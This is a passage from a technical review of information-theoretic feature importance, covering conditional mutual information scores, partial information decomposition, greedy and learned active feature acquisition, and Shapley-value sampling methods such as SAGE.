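One argument for the average over the maximum is that the maxima need not sum to the total information. The pump's three maxima sum to 1.25 bits, although the features together provide 0.954 bits, and with four switch readings the sum is 3.5 bits. Catav and colleagues prove only that the sum is never less than the total. The maximum therefore cannot be used to measure a feature's share of the information. However, *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no clear reason to expect importance to be additive, particularly when features interact. The same paper questions why importance should depend on every possible submodel. That objection also applies to the maximum, because a single unusual conditioning set can determine it.

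A second reply is that the analyst can group the copies first, as with leave-one-out scores. If the four switch readings count as one player, the averages return to 0.651 and 0.151. Taking the maximum requires no grouping, which helps when correlated features don't fall into clear groups. But ranking by the maximum is a poor way to choose a small set of features, because the four readings would take the first four places and together provide only 0.549 bits.

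The maximum can also give credit to a feature that is unrelated to the output. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) describes a case in which smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earaches. A researcher wants to predict cancer from gum and earaches but has no data on smoking. Earaches are independent of cancer, but among people who chew gum, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers.

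Suppose that smoking and earaches are independent fair bits, that smokers and only smokers get cancer, and that people chew gum if they smoke or have an earache. Earaches alone then provide no information about cancer, but they provide 0.189 bits given gum chewing. The subset-maximum score for earaches is 0.189 bits, and their average score is half that. An observer who knows who chews gum can use this information, but a scientist looking for causes could easily misread the score.

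Harel and colleagues, one of whom also worked on MCI, prove that a global score based on maxima cannot in general equal the mean of local scores based on maxima, even when the underlying local values average to the global ones, because each case can reach its maximum with a different conditioning set. If we score the pump's switch in each of the eight cases by the drop in entropy for that case, the eight maxima average 0.887 bits, whereas the global maximum is 0.75 bits. The subset average avoids this problem because it is linear.

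### Ultra-marginal feature importance

*Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (Janssen, Guan and Robeva, 2022) keeps the aim of MCI but replaces its search over feature sets. The paper lists three shortcomings of MCI: the number of models to train grows exponentially with the number of features, unrelated features can score above zero, and correlated features that interact can score too low.

The letter-and-digit example from Griffith and Koch shows the third problem. The first feature provides 1 bit alone (the shared letter) and 1 bit given the second feature (the XOR of their digits). Its maximum is therefore 1 bit, because conditioning on the second feature adds the synergistic XOR bit but removes the letter bit, which the second feature already provides.

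Ultra-marginal feature importance, or UMFI, removes the overlap before conditioning. To score X_i, the analyst transforms the features into a new set of variables Ŝ that meets three conditions:

- Ŝ is a function of the original features.
- Ŝ is independent of X_i.
- Ŝ and X_i together have as much information about the output as all the original features.

The score is then I(Y;X_i|Ŝ). In the letter-and-digit example, removing the letter from the second feature leaves only its digit, and the first feature scores 2 bits given that digit. In the pump example with a copied switch, removing the dependence on A from D leaves nothing, so A again scores 0.75. The analyst needs only one transformation and two model evaluations per feature.

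Janssen and colleagues also propose axioms. They keep elimination and require that redundant features not change the other scores and that copies score equally. The last axiom is that a feature scores above zero if and only if it is "blood related" to the output, meaning that one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or that they have a common cause. Earaches and cancer are not blood related, because their only connection is a shared effect, gum chewing.

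For jointly Gaussian data, Janssen and colleagues prove that linear regression can construct Ŝ and that the resulting score satisfies the first two axioms. It also satisfies the third if the distribution has no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. In a Gaussian version of the gum example, regression subtracts the effect of earaches from gum chewing. This leaves a noisy measure of smoking, and earaches add nothing to that measure. They report better results than with MCI on simulated and real data, especially with unrelated features and correlated interactions.

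Outside the Gaussian case, the three conditions can be impossible to meet or too weak to determine a single score. In the binary gum example, everyone with an earache chews gum, so no transformation can be independent of earaches and still keep the information about cancer. In a two-input XOR, both B and A XOR B are valid choices of Ŝ for scoring A, since each is independent of A and loses no information. With B, A scores 1 bit, but with A XOR B it scores 0, because Ŝ is already the output. Linear regression would leave B unchanged and give the sensible answer, but the definition does not require linear regression.

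### Keeping three numbers for each feature

A subset-maximum score of 0.75 does not show whether the switch has a copy, but an analyst can tell by also computing the smallest CMI. Hi-Fi (high-order interactions for feature importance), which Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues designed for regression, is based on this idea. Lazic, Barà and colleagues (2026) adapt it to classification and to CMI in *Information-theoretic quantification of high-order feature effects in classification problems*.

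For each feature, Hi-Fi looks for the conditioning set that makes its CMI smallest, S_min, and the one that makes it largest, S_max. It then splits the largest value into three parts:

- unique = I(Y;X_i|S_min)
- redundant = I(Y;X_i) − I(Y;X_i|S_min)
- synergistic = I(Y;X_i|S_max) − I(Y;X_i)

For the pump's switch, the smallest CMI is the marginal score, so the parts are 0.549 unique, 0 redundant and 0.201 synergistic. Adding a copy of the switch lowers the smallest CMI to zero. All 0.549 of the unique information becomes redundant, and the synergistic part stays at 0.201.

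Lazic and colleagues search greedily because an exhaustive search would have to consider every conditioning set. To find S_min, they start with the empty set and repeatedly add the feature that lowers the CMI of X_i the most, stopping when the best candidate no longer lowers it significantly. They find S_max the same way, but add the feature that raises the CMI the most. They count a change as significant if it exceeds 95% of the changes they get by shuffling the candidate's values 100 times. The two searches take roughly n² evaluations for n candidate features, or fewer if they stop early.

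A greedy search can stop too soon. In three-bit parity, conditioning on either of the other bits alone leaves the CMI of X₁ at zero, so the search for S_max ends with the empty set. All three parts are then zero, although X₁ provides one bit of information when both other bits are known.

Lazic and colleagues first tested Hi-Fi on simulated data with two classes and Gaussian features, using a nearest-neighbour estimator of CMI, 1,000 examples per class and 100 repetitions. In three small systems, the method found the intended effect and little else:

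| Difference between the two classes | Main part found |
|---|---|
| The mean of one feature shifts | unique, for that feature |
| The correlation between two features changes from 0.5 to −0.5 | synergistic, for both |
| The means of two features with a correlation of 0.99 shift together | redundant, for both |

A system with six features combined these effects. The estimates stayed close to the true values, and the two features with a changing correlation always selected each other for S_max. The search for S_min was less reliable. In theory, the fourth feature belongs in S_min for each of the first three, but the search included it in only 89%, 16% and 17% of the repetitions, respectively. In another test, with uniformly distributed features, the method found less synergy with 300 examples than with 1,000.

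They then applied Hi-Fi to 572 samples with the 50 genes that Catav and colleagues had used. Most of the ten genes with established links to breast cancer had high maximum CMIs, and most of their information was redundant. BCL11A, for example, overlapped with SLC22A5 and LFNG. Several other genes also scored highly, including some with no known link to the disease. A classifier that used the genes in order of maximum CMI reached higher accuracy with fewer genes than one that used the mRMR order, but the older method RELIEFF did about as well as Hi-Fi. Ranking by the maximum ignores the split into parts, so this comparison does not test whether the split helps choose features.

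### PIDF

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Data Interpretability and Feature Selection*, also report three numbers per feature. Their objection to MCI is that it gives equal scores to three equally informative features even if two of them are copies and the third is irreplaceable. Their method, PIDF, reports the marginal score along with two new quantities:

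- feature-wise synergy = largest CMI − marginal score
- feature-wise redundancy = largest CMI − leave-one-out score

PIDF's synergy is the same as Hi-Fi's, but its redundancy can differ. When the pump's switch has a copy, PIDF gives 0.75 bits of redundancy and Hi-Fi gives 0.549. PIDF counts everything the switch could contribute that the copy makes unnecessary, including the switch's synergy with the power lines. Westphal and colleagues describe the redundancy as the gap between the largest and smallest reductions in uncertainty, but the leave-one-out score is not always the smallest reduction, and for a switch without a copy it is the largest.

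PIDF searches in the opposite direction from Hi-Fi. It starts with all the other features and considers them in order of the information they share with the scored feature, removing any whose presence lowers that feature's CMI. Starting from the full set lets it find the synergy in three-bit parity. But it can fail when there are several copies. If the dataset has four readings of the switch, removing any one of the other three leaves the scored reading's CMI at zero, so PIDF removes none of them and never reaches the set that gives 0.75 bits.

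PIDF first selects the features with positive leave-one-out scores. It then considers the rest in order of their largest CMI and adds each one unless it shares information with a feature already chosen. If the pump dataset included a duplicate of the switch reading, PIDF would select B and C, then one of the two switch readings, and reject the other. On eight small synthetic datasets, some of which Westphal and colleagues designed to expose weaknesses in other methods, PIDF selected the correct features every time.

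In PIDF's analysis of California housing data, longitude and latitude predicted prices synergistically, since together they give a location. Proximity to the ocean was redundant with longitude but not with latitude, which makes sense because the coast runs roughly north to south.

PIDF's results for breast-cancer genes are harder to interpret. It found synergy between the gene CDK6 and several others, which Westphal and colleagues attribute to CDK6 regulating those genes normally in healthy cells and becoming overactive in cancerous ones. That explanation fits their description of the dataset as covering people with and without cancer, but the versions that Catav and Lazic used contain only cancer patients and have the subtype as the output. Lazic and colleagues note that PIDF found less redundancy and synergy than Hi-Fi did, and that the two methods define these terms differently.

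Neither method can separate redundancy from synergy when the two cancel out. In the letter-and-digit example, each feature provides 1 bit whether or not the other is known. Hi-Fi classifies that bit as unique, and PIDF reports no redundancy and no synergy. But neither feature has any unique information, since both contain the letter and the XOR requires both digits.

### Partial information decomposition

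Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition, or PID, to separate redundancy from synergy. With two features, it gives the four parts described earlier. With more features, PID divides the information into parts, called atoms, according to which sets of features provide it. For the pump, one atom is the information that an observer could get from A alone, or from B and C together, but not from B or C alone.

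Williams and Beer arrange these atoms in a lattice, where the redundant information at each position includes all the redundant information at the positions below it. With a rule for measuring redundancy, an analyst can work up from the bottom, calculating each atom by subtracting all the atoms below it from the redundancy at its position.

The rule has to supply most of the constraints on the atoms. Three features have 18 atoms but only seven mutual informations, one for each non-empty set of features. Five features have 7,579 atoms and 31 mutual informations. Westphal and colleagues cite a figure of about 5 × 10²² atoms for nine variables, one of which is the output, as a reason to use only three numbers per feature.

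An analyst can avoid most of the atoms by treating several features as one. The table shows how the pump's information splits between the switch and the pair of power lines under Williams and Beer's measure and under the rule that independent features have no redundancy. These are the two rules that split the AND gate differently.

| Rule | Unique to the switch | Unique to the lines | Redundant | Synergistic |
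|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.344 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.406 |
| No redundancy if independent | 0.549 | 0.204 | 0 | 0.201 |

The second row matches Hi-Fi's result for the switch. Under the first rule, all the information that the power lines give about the pump is redundant with the switch, even though the state of the switch gives no information about the lines.

Wollstadt and colleagues use PID to define a feature's relevance, given the features already chosen, as its unique information plus its synergy with them. This sum is the CMI, so it is 0.75 for the switch in both rows of the table, before rounding. A selector can use the CMI to choose a feature, and the decomposition helps to explain the choice. But their procedure adds features one at a time, and in tests by Westphal and colleagues it missed both inputs of an XOR.

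### Axioms that cannot all hold

The dispute over PID is about which properties its parts should have. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's measure does not fully capture redundancy, and proposes a geometric alternative for two features that keeps every part non-negative. A common test case has two independent fair bits as features and the pair of bits as the output. Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of redundancy because each feature provides 1 bit about every output value, even though the two features provide different bits. The identity axiom rules this out by requiring that, when the output is the pair of features, the redundancy equal the mutual information between them, which is zero here.

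The identity axiom works for two features, but *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that with three, no measure satisfies it together with Williams and Beer's axioms and non-negative atoms. In the counterexample, which *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) also discusses, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair bits, X₃ is their XOR, and the output is all three bits. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the output has an entropy of 2 bits.

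Each feature provides 1 bit about the output. That bit must be in the atom for information available both from that feature and from the other two together, but not from either of those two alone. It is not unique to the feature, because the other two together determine the whole output. It is also not redundant with either of them alone, because the features are independent in pairs and the identity axiom applies. The same reasoning applies to all three features, which gives three separate 1-bit atoms that add up to 3 bits, although the output has only 2.

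Some researchers responded by rejecting the identity axiom, which is specific to PID. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that even without that axiom, no PID can have all three of these properties of ordinary mutual information: it is never negative, it does not change when someone relabels the values of a variable, and it obeys a chain rule for outputs with two components. Under that chain rule, the redundancy about a pair (T₁,T₂) equals the redundancy about T₁ plus the redundancy about T₂ given T₁.

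A two-bit output shows the conflict. Let T₁ and T₂ be independent fair bits, and let the features be T₁ and T₁ XOR T₂. If we take T₁ first, the redundancy is zero because the second feature has no information about T₁. Once we know T₁, the first feature adds nothing about T₂, so the redundancy is zero again and the total is 0 bits. If we take T₂ first, the redundancy is zero because the first feature has no information about T₂. Once we know T₂, however, each feature determines T₁, so the redundancy is 1 bit and the total is 1 bit. The total therefore depends on which component of the output we take first.

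Allowing some negative atoms does not alone resolve this. Matthias and colleagues point out that the proof needs only two consequences of non-negativity: a feature with no information about the output shares none, and two features that each determine the output share all the information about it. A PID that keeps both properties must give up either the chain rule or the requirement that the order of the output's components not matter.

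## Conditioning on what has been observed so far

A doctor who orders tests one at a time already has some results and wants to know how much the next test is likely to add to them. Researchers call this problem active feature acquisition or dynamic feature selection. The conditioning set S is the set of features acquired so far, so an analyst doesn't need to weight different sets or search for the one that gives the largest value. A copy of an acquired feature has zero value, but copies that haven't been acquired don't reduce a feature's value.

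### CMI at the observed values

The observer also knows the values of the acquired features, written x_S. The CMI given observed values is

I(Y;X_i|x_S) = H(Y|x_S) − E[H(Y|x_S,X_i)]

where the expectation runs over the values that X_i might take, given x_S. The ordinary CMI is the average of this quantity over x_S. The 0.156 bits for power line B given the switch, for example, are the mean of 0 bits when the switch is off and 0.311 bits when it is on, so nobody who has looked at the switch is ever in a position where B is worth 0.156.

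The greedy policy acquires the feature with the highest CMI given the observed values, then recalculates. For the pump, it starts with the switch. If the switch is off, the pump is off and the policy stops. Otherwise, it checks B. If B is live, the pump is running and the policy stops. If not, it checks C, which now provides one full bit of information about the output. The policy always determines the output and uses 1.75 features on average, whereas a fixed set would need all three features to do the same. If features have different costs, a common version divides each feature's CMI by its cost. For the pump, this version would start with a power line if reading the switch cost more than about eleven times as much as reading the line.

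### From tracking roads to explaining predictions

Geman and Jedynak (1996), in *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images*, compared this strategy to the game of Twenty Questions. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the possible positions of a road. Each question is a filter that responds to a short segment of road at a particular place in the image. The program picks the filter expected to remove the most uncertainty given the earlier results, applies it, and updates the distribution. Given a starting point and direction, it followed highways in southern France for about 100 kilometres without help, in images with ten-metre resolution.

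Information pursuit uses the same rule to make predictions that people can follow. A user writes a set of questions about the input, such as whether a bird has a certain bill shape. The program repeatedly selects the question with the highest CMI given the answers so far, and stops when one prediction is probable enough. Since the prediction depends only on those answers, the sequence of questions and answers fully explains it.

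*Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated patient who reports itching skin. The program asked about skin conditions, and its eleventh question revealed that the patient had painful urination. That left two likely diseases, and further questions raised the probability of genital herpes to 80%. The method needs questions that are easy to understand and informative enough to keep explanations short. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write the questions and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to answer them.

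Such a sequence explains a single prediction, but it is a poor measure of feature relevance. Once the pump's switch is on, B and C tie. If the program happens to check B first and finds it dead, B gets 0.311 bits and C gets 1 bit. If it checks C first and finds it dead, the scores are reversed. If it checks B first and finds it live, C never appears in the explanation, although the two lines are interchangeable.

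### Training a network to choose the next feature

Calculating the CMI of every candidate requires the distribution of each unseen feature given the observed values. Earlier programs learned these distributions with generative models, which are hard to train and slow to use. Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed about 47 seconds per question with such a model on images of handwritten digits. In 2023, they and Covert, Qiu and colleagues proposed similar ways to skip the calculation, the latter in *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*.

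Both methods train two neural networks. The policy network takes the observed values and picks the next feature, and the predictor network takes the observed values and gives a probability for each output value. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a training case and hide all but a random subset of its features.
2. Let the policy pick a hidden feature, and reveal its value.
3. Let the predictor estimate the output, and compute the log loss.
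4. Adjust both networks to reduce that loss.

As with LOCO, the lowest possible expected log loss is the remaining entropy, which is H(Y|x_S) − I(Y;X_i|x_S) if the policy picks X_i. The policy cannot change the first term, so it minimises the loss by picking the feature with the highest CMI. Covert and colleagues prove that at the global optimum the predictor gives the true probabilities and the policy makes the greedy choice, provided every subset can occur in training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues minimise a Kullback–Leibler divergence that differs from the log loss only by a constant, and prove a similar result.

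The choice of a feature is discrete, so gradients cannot pass through it directly. During training, Covert and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation that mixes several features, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a related method. Both groups start with random subsets and later switch to the subsets that the current policy produces, so that training focuses on the inputs the networks will receive in use. The trained policy chooses a feature in one pass through the network, but it does not output CMI values. An analyst who wants these values needs a method that estimates them, such as DIME.

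Covert and colleagues compared their policy with several alternatives on six tabular datasets. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, averaged over budgets of one to ten features.

| Task | Trained greedy policy | Best fixed ranking or set | CMI from a generative model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 93.9 | 92.3 | 89.0 | 85.9 |
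| Particle type (MiniBooNE) | 94.5 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 69.2 |
| Diabetes | 96.0 | 95.9 | 90.5 | 83.1 |
| Bleeding risk | 72.6 | 71.3 | 70.2 | 60.6 |
| Need for breathing support | 84.5 | 83.1 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| Response to fluids | 86.6 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 78.1 |

The greedy policy performed best on all six tasks, but its lead over the best fixed choice was only 0.1 to 3.3 points. The generative and reinforcement learning methods could also adapt to each case, but they did worse than that fixed choice on every task, so adapting helps only if the networks learn to do it well. The policy's advantage was larger on handwritten digits, where it reached almost 90% accuracy with 10 of the 784 pixels, about ten points above the best alternative.

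Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured accuracy across different numbers of questions. Their method beat two reinforcement learning methods on all five datasets in the main comparison. It did better than the generative version of information pursuit on two of these and slightly worse on three, but needed only 0.11 seconds per question on the digits. On a simulated task with 200 diseases, it diagnosed 68.1% of patients correctly after 20 questions, compared with 55.6% for a generative method. The generative method did slightly better on two medical datasets with only about 500 training cases each. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had predicted this, because a generative model whose assumptions fit the data can learn from fewer examples.

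### When greedy selection is near-optimal

Greedy selection, which adds the best next feature at each step, does not always find the best set. Its classic guarantee applies to submodular functions, which Golovin and Krause (2010) describe as having diminishing returns: adding an element to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. I(Y;S) is submodular only if a feature's CMI never rises as S grows. Nemhauser and colleagues showed in 1978 that if a submodular function also never falls as the set grows, greedy selection of k elements achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest value possible with k elements.

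I(Y;S) is submodular if the features are independent of one another given the output. In that case,

I(Y;X_i|S) = H(X_i|S) − H(X_i|Y)

The second term does not depend on S, and the first can only fall as S grows. The pump's features do not meet this condition, and their CMI values rise as the observer learns more.

Golovin and Krause extended the guarantee to policies that observe each result before choosing the next test. A problem is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from a test, given the values observed so far, never rises as the policy observes more values. If an extra observation also never lowers the expected value, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of tests.

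Information about an output can violate this condition even when the features have no synergy on average. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and that two tests are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The second test gives 0.211 bits about the disease alone and an average of 0.120 bits once the first result is known, so returns diminish on average. But a positive first result raises the probability of disease from 10% to 50%, and the second test then gives 0.531 bits. The greedy choice might still be good in such a problem, but a proof could not rely on adaptive submodularity.

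*Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) proves that greedy selection is near-optimal for some problems with noisy observations. The guarantee depends on a separability condition on the noise, and the paper gives examples where greedy selection fails to pick informative tests because separability is too low. Covert and colleagues cite it for the finding that feature acquisition is not adaptive submodular in general.

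Another guarantee covers problems without noise, where each hypothesis fixes the result of every test and the aim is to identify the true hypothesis. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) reports that the greedy policy's expected cost is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is 7.9. It is NP-hard to find a policy whose factor grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

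Prediction usually doesn't require identifying the correct hypothesis. The pump has eight hypotheses, one for each possible combination of feature values, but an observer only needs to know which of two output values is correct. Golovin and colleagues construct problems of this kind with n hypotheses in which greedy information gain uses on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the optimal strategy. This happens because some tests are much more useful together than separately.

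Their alternative considers every pair of hypotheses that give different outputs and weights each pair by its probability. It chooses the test expected to remove the most weight, where a pair is removed once either hypothesis is ruled out. This objective is adaptive submodular, and the policy's expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum. For many independent features, the bound is too loose to be useful. With n fair bits it is about 1.39n + 1 times the optimum, but acquiring every feature costs at most n times the optimum.

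### XOR and context features

XOR shows why the greedy policy has no general guarantee. Let Y = A XOR B, and add two weak features that each match Y 60% of the time, with independent errors. With a budget of two features, the greedy policy acquires the weak ones and gets 0.057 bits of information about Y, although A and B together would give the full bit. Making the weak features weaker brings the greedy policy's share of the optimum as close to zero as we like.

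A related problem occurs when one feature identifies which of the others matters. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with d random bits and an indicator of which bit equals the output. The best policy uses two features, the indicator and then the bit it points to. The indicator alone gives no information about the output, so the greedy policy reads one of the bits first. It then reads the indicator, and needs a third feature unless the indicator points to the bit it has already read, so it uses 3 − 1/d features on average.

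A bad start can be much more harmful. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called CUBE-NM, in which a context feature shows which block of ten features is informative. Without noise, the greedy policy needs an average of 13(2c + 1)/16 features for c contexts, which is 5.69 for three contexts and 8.94 for five. The best policy needs an average of only 3.25 whenever there are at least two contexts.

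Some interactions do not mislead the greedy policy. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) considers a feature that is informative only once the observer knows a common effect of the feature and the output. This effect is informative on its own, so the greedy policy acquires it first. In the example with smoking, gum and earaches, the policy would ask about gum first. If the person chews gum, asking about earaches is then expected to provide 0.252 bits of information.

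Norcliffe and colleagues prove that greedy selection would solve the indicator problem if it scored each feature by the average of I(Y;X_i|x_S,x_U) over the possible values x_U of all the other unseen features. This is the leave-one-out score given the values already observed. They do not use it because it is too hard to compute. Like the leave-one-out score, it also gives zero to any feature that has an exact copy.

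They also object to CMI as a goal for someone who has to make a single guess. Suppose one test would leave three diseases with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another would leave them with 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The first test leaves less entropy, 1 bit against 1.18, but the best guess is then right only 50% of the time, compared with 70% after the second.

### Planning several features ahead

Reinforcement learning can in principle solve these problems because it trains a policy on the final prediction rather than the gain from each step, so the policy can learn to acquire a context feature that becomes useful only later. Training is difficult because a reward at the end reveals little about which choices were good, and the number of possible situations is very large.

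Schütz and colleagues compared greedy, reinforcement learning and other methods on the same datasets with a shared predictor. When policies could stop early, greedy methods were often among the best. AACO, which looks ahead without reinforcement learning, had a clear advantage on three datasets, including CUBE-NM. The reinforcement learning methods generally did not match it, and many varied widely between runs. Of the four policies whose choices they plotted on CUBE-NM, only one learned to acquire the context feature consistently, and it did not always acquire it first. Fixed feature sets were among the best methods on three datasets when every case had the same budget. Schütz and colleagues conclude that many real datasets have too little of this structure to make planning worthwhile.

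*BRiG-AFA* (Feng, Li and Li, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a series of ordinary regressions. One network predicts the loss after acquiring one more feature. A second predicts the loss with two features left to acquire, using the first network's estimate for the best final step, and so on up to the full budget. Compared with using the one-step network throughout, this planning raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on a version of CUBE-NM with a budget of two, and from 39.6% to 49.8% on clothing images with four of 20 pixels. On MiniBooNE, it lowered accuracy by up to one point for small budgets and raised it by 0.9 points for larger ones. The clothing result is weaker than it looks, because the one-step policy barely beat random selection, averaging 52.6% across five budgets against 52.4%. The paper does not compare the method with other recent planning methods.

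A more limited approach is to score pairs of features. Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026), in *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, compare the information from each single feature with the joint information from each unseen pair, subtract the costs, and acquire one feature from the best option. They tested the policy on simulated data with an XOR pair that cost 6 units. With a budget of 8, its accuracy was 7.7 points above the average of three other methods. With budgets of 3 and 5, it was more than 5 points below that average, because the policy spent its budget on part of a pair that it could not complete. Excluding pairs that exceeded the budget turned these losses into gains of about 6 points.

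The benefit of scoring pairs mostly disappeared on real data. The policy did well on a dataset of intensive-care patients when the budget was small, but Li and colleagues got the same advantage without the pair scores. On MiniBooNE, the policy was significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons. Like the pairwise criteria, it fails on three-bit parity.

### Selectors with access to the whole input

Some methods use the full input to choose features for each case, in order to explain a prediction rather than reduce the number of measurements. A selector network takes the full input and picks a few features, and a predictor network receives only those. L2X and INVASE, two well-known methods of this type, train both networks together to predict the output.

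Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that the selector can then pass the answer to the predictor through its choice of features, a problem known as label leakage. For the pump, a selector could reveal B whenever the pump is running and C whenever it is not. The predictor would always be right without using the value of either feature, and an analyst might conclude that the switch is irrelevant.

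This also happens in practice. L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy while revealing a single pixel per image. Jethani and colleagues tested the same pixels with a separate predictor, trained on random subsets so it could not learn the selector's code. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits. They also prove that if the input determines the output and there are at least as many features as classes, the training objective favours revealing at most one feature.

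The selector can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter, like the indicator in Norcliffe's example, because it uses the indicator to find the relevant bit and then reveals only that bit. In three simulated datasets with such a feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, although it was relevant in every case.

A sequential policy cannot leak the label in this way if it uses only acquired values. Its next choice depends only on x_S, which the predictor already has, so the choice adds no information about the output. Covert and colleagues need this property for their proof that the best predictor gives p(y|x_S) whatever the policy. The policy must also acquire an indicator before using it, so the indicator appears in the record of what the policy used.

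For explanations that start from the full input, Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random subsets and the selector to choose features that work well with that predictor. REAL-X selected the branching feature in every case across the three simulations. On the digits, the separate predictor reached 86.7% accuracy using REAL-X's selections, compared with 50.3% using INVASE's. Two radiologists ranked the explanations from four methods on 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

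REAL-X prevents the selector from passing the output to the predictor in code, but the selector's choice of features can still depend on the output. Suppose the output is A XOR B and the dataset has twenty other features that each match it 60% of the time, with independent errors. A selector that reveals one feature can compute the output from A and B, then reveal a weak feature that matches it. A predictor with the correct probabilities then gives the true output a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.263 bits. A sequential policy has to choose the weak feature before it can tell whether the feature matches, so its expected gain is only 0.029 bits, the feature's mutual information with the output.

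## The number of subsets, and what sampling can save

A doctor who orders tests one at a time conditions on a single set at each step, but the averaged and maximum scores use every possible conditioning set. A dataset with n features has 2^n subsets, because each feature is either in or out, and half of these subsets leave out the feature being scored. Scoring every feature by enumeration requires computing I(Y;S) for all 2^n subsets S.

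| Features | Sets | Conditioning sets per feature | Time at a billion sets per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 5.4 × 10⁸ | 1 second |
| 112 | 5.2 × 10³³ | 2.6 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 784 | 1.0 × 10²³⁶ | 5.1 × 10²³⁵ | 3.2 × 10²¹⁹ years |

The last row uses the number of pixels in the handwritten-digit images. A billion sets per second is very optimistic. If each set needs a newly trained model and training takes one second, 30 features take 34 years. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) enumerates every set to get true values in its experiments, but only for datasets with fewer than 30 features.

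### Sampling random orderings

The usual way to approximate the subset average is to sample orderings of the features:

1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Start with the empty set and add the features one at a time in that order.
3. At each step, record the gain, which is the information in the set after the addition minus the information before it.
4. Repeat with new orderings, and average the gains for each feature.

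The features that come before X_i in a random ordering form a conditioning set, and each set occurs with probability equal to its Shapley weight, so the estimated scores are correct on average. One ordering takes n + 1 set evaluations and gives a gain for every feature. The gains in each ordering add up to the total information, so the estimated scores do too, however few orderings the analyst samples.

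The standard error of an average over M orderings is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the gains. The number of subsets does not appear in this formula. For the pump's switch, the gain is 0.549, 0.656 or 0.75 bits, each with probability 1/3, so σ is 0.082 bits. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 bits takes (0.082/0.01)², or about 68, orderings. The pump has only six orderings, so sampling is unnecessary, but a feature among 784 with the same σ would also need about 68.

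*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) proves a guarantee that covers all the features at once. If no feature's gains span a range wider than R, the probability that any of n scores is off by ε or more is at most

2n exp(−2Mε²/R²)

The required M grows only logarithmically with the number of features. For an output with at most 1 bit of entropy, R is at most 1. Getting every score to within 0.01 bits with 95% confidence then takes about 35,000 orderings for 30 features and 52,000 for 784. Each ordering requires one set evaluation per feature, so the 52,000 orderings require about 41 million evaluations. The bound is conservative because most gains vary over much less than 1 bit.

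Stratified sampling reduces the spread by drawing conditioning sets of each size separately. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) credits Maleki and colleagues with this idea and with the first error bounds for a finite number of samples. For the pump, the switch's gain depends only on how many features the observer already knows, so one set of each size gives the exact average.

### SAGE's sampling and stopping rule

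In each round, SAGE samples one case and one ordering of the features, reveals the case's features in that order, and records how much each one lowers the model's loss. Covert and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates falls in proportion to 1/M over M rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The variance falls at this rate however SAGE fills in the hidden features, but with more rounds the estimates approach the right scores only if the replacement values come from the correct conditional distribution.

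A gain measured on one case is noisier than an average over all cases. For a pump model with the true probabilities, the switch's gain has a standard deviation of 0.58 bits, so a standard error of 0.01 bits takes about 3,370 rounds, compared with 68 orderings when each gain is averaged over all cases. But each round takes much less computation than an ordering run on every case. In a dataset of 10,000 cases, 68 such orderings would take as much computation as 680,000 rounds. Covert and colleagues found that SAGE needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the model evaluations required to score each case accurately and then average the scores.

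SAGE stops when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For the pump, the gap is 0.5 bits, so with a fraction of 1% the standard errors have to fall below 0.005 bits. That takes about 270 orderings if each gain is exact.

### The weighted-regression alternative

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression problem. Suppose we approximate the information in every set by adding up one coefficient β_i for each feature in it. The best coefficients minimise

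Σ_S w(S) [ Σ_{i in S} β_i − I(Y;S) ]²

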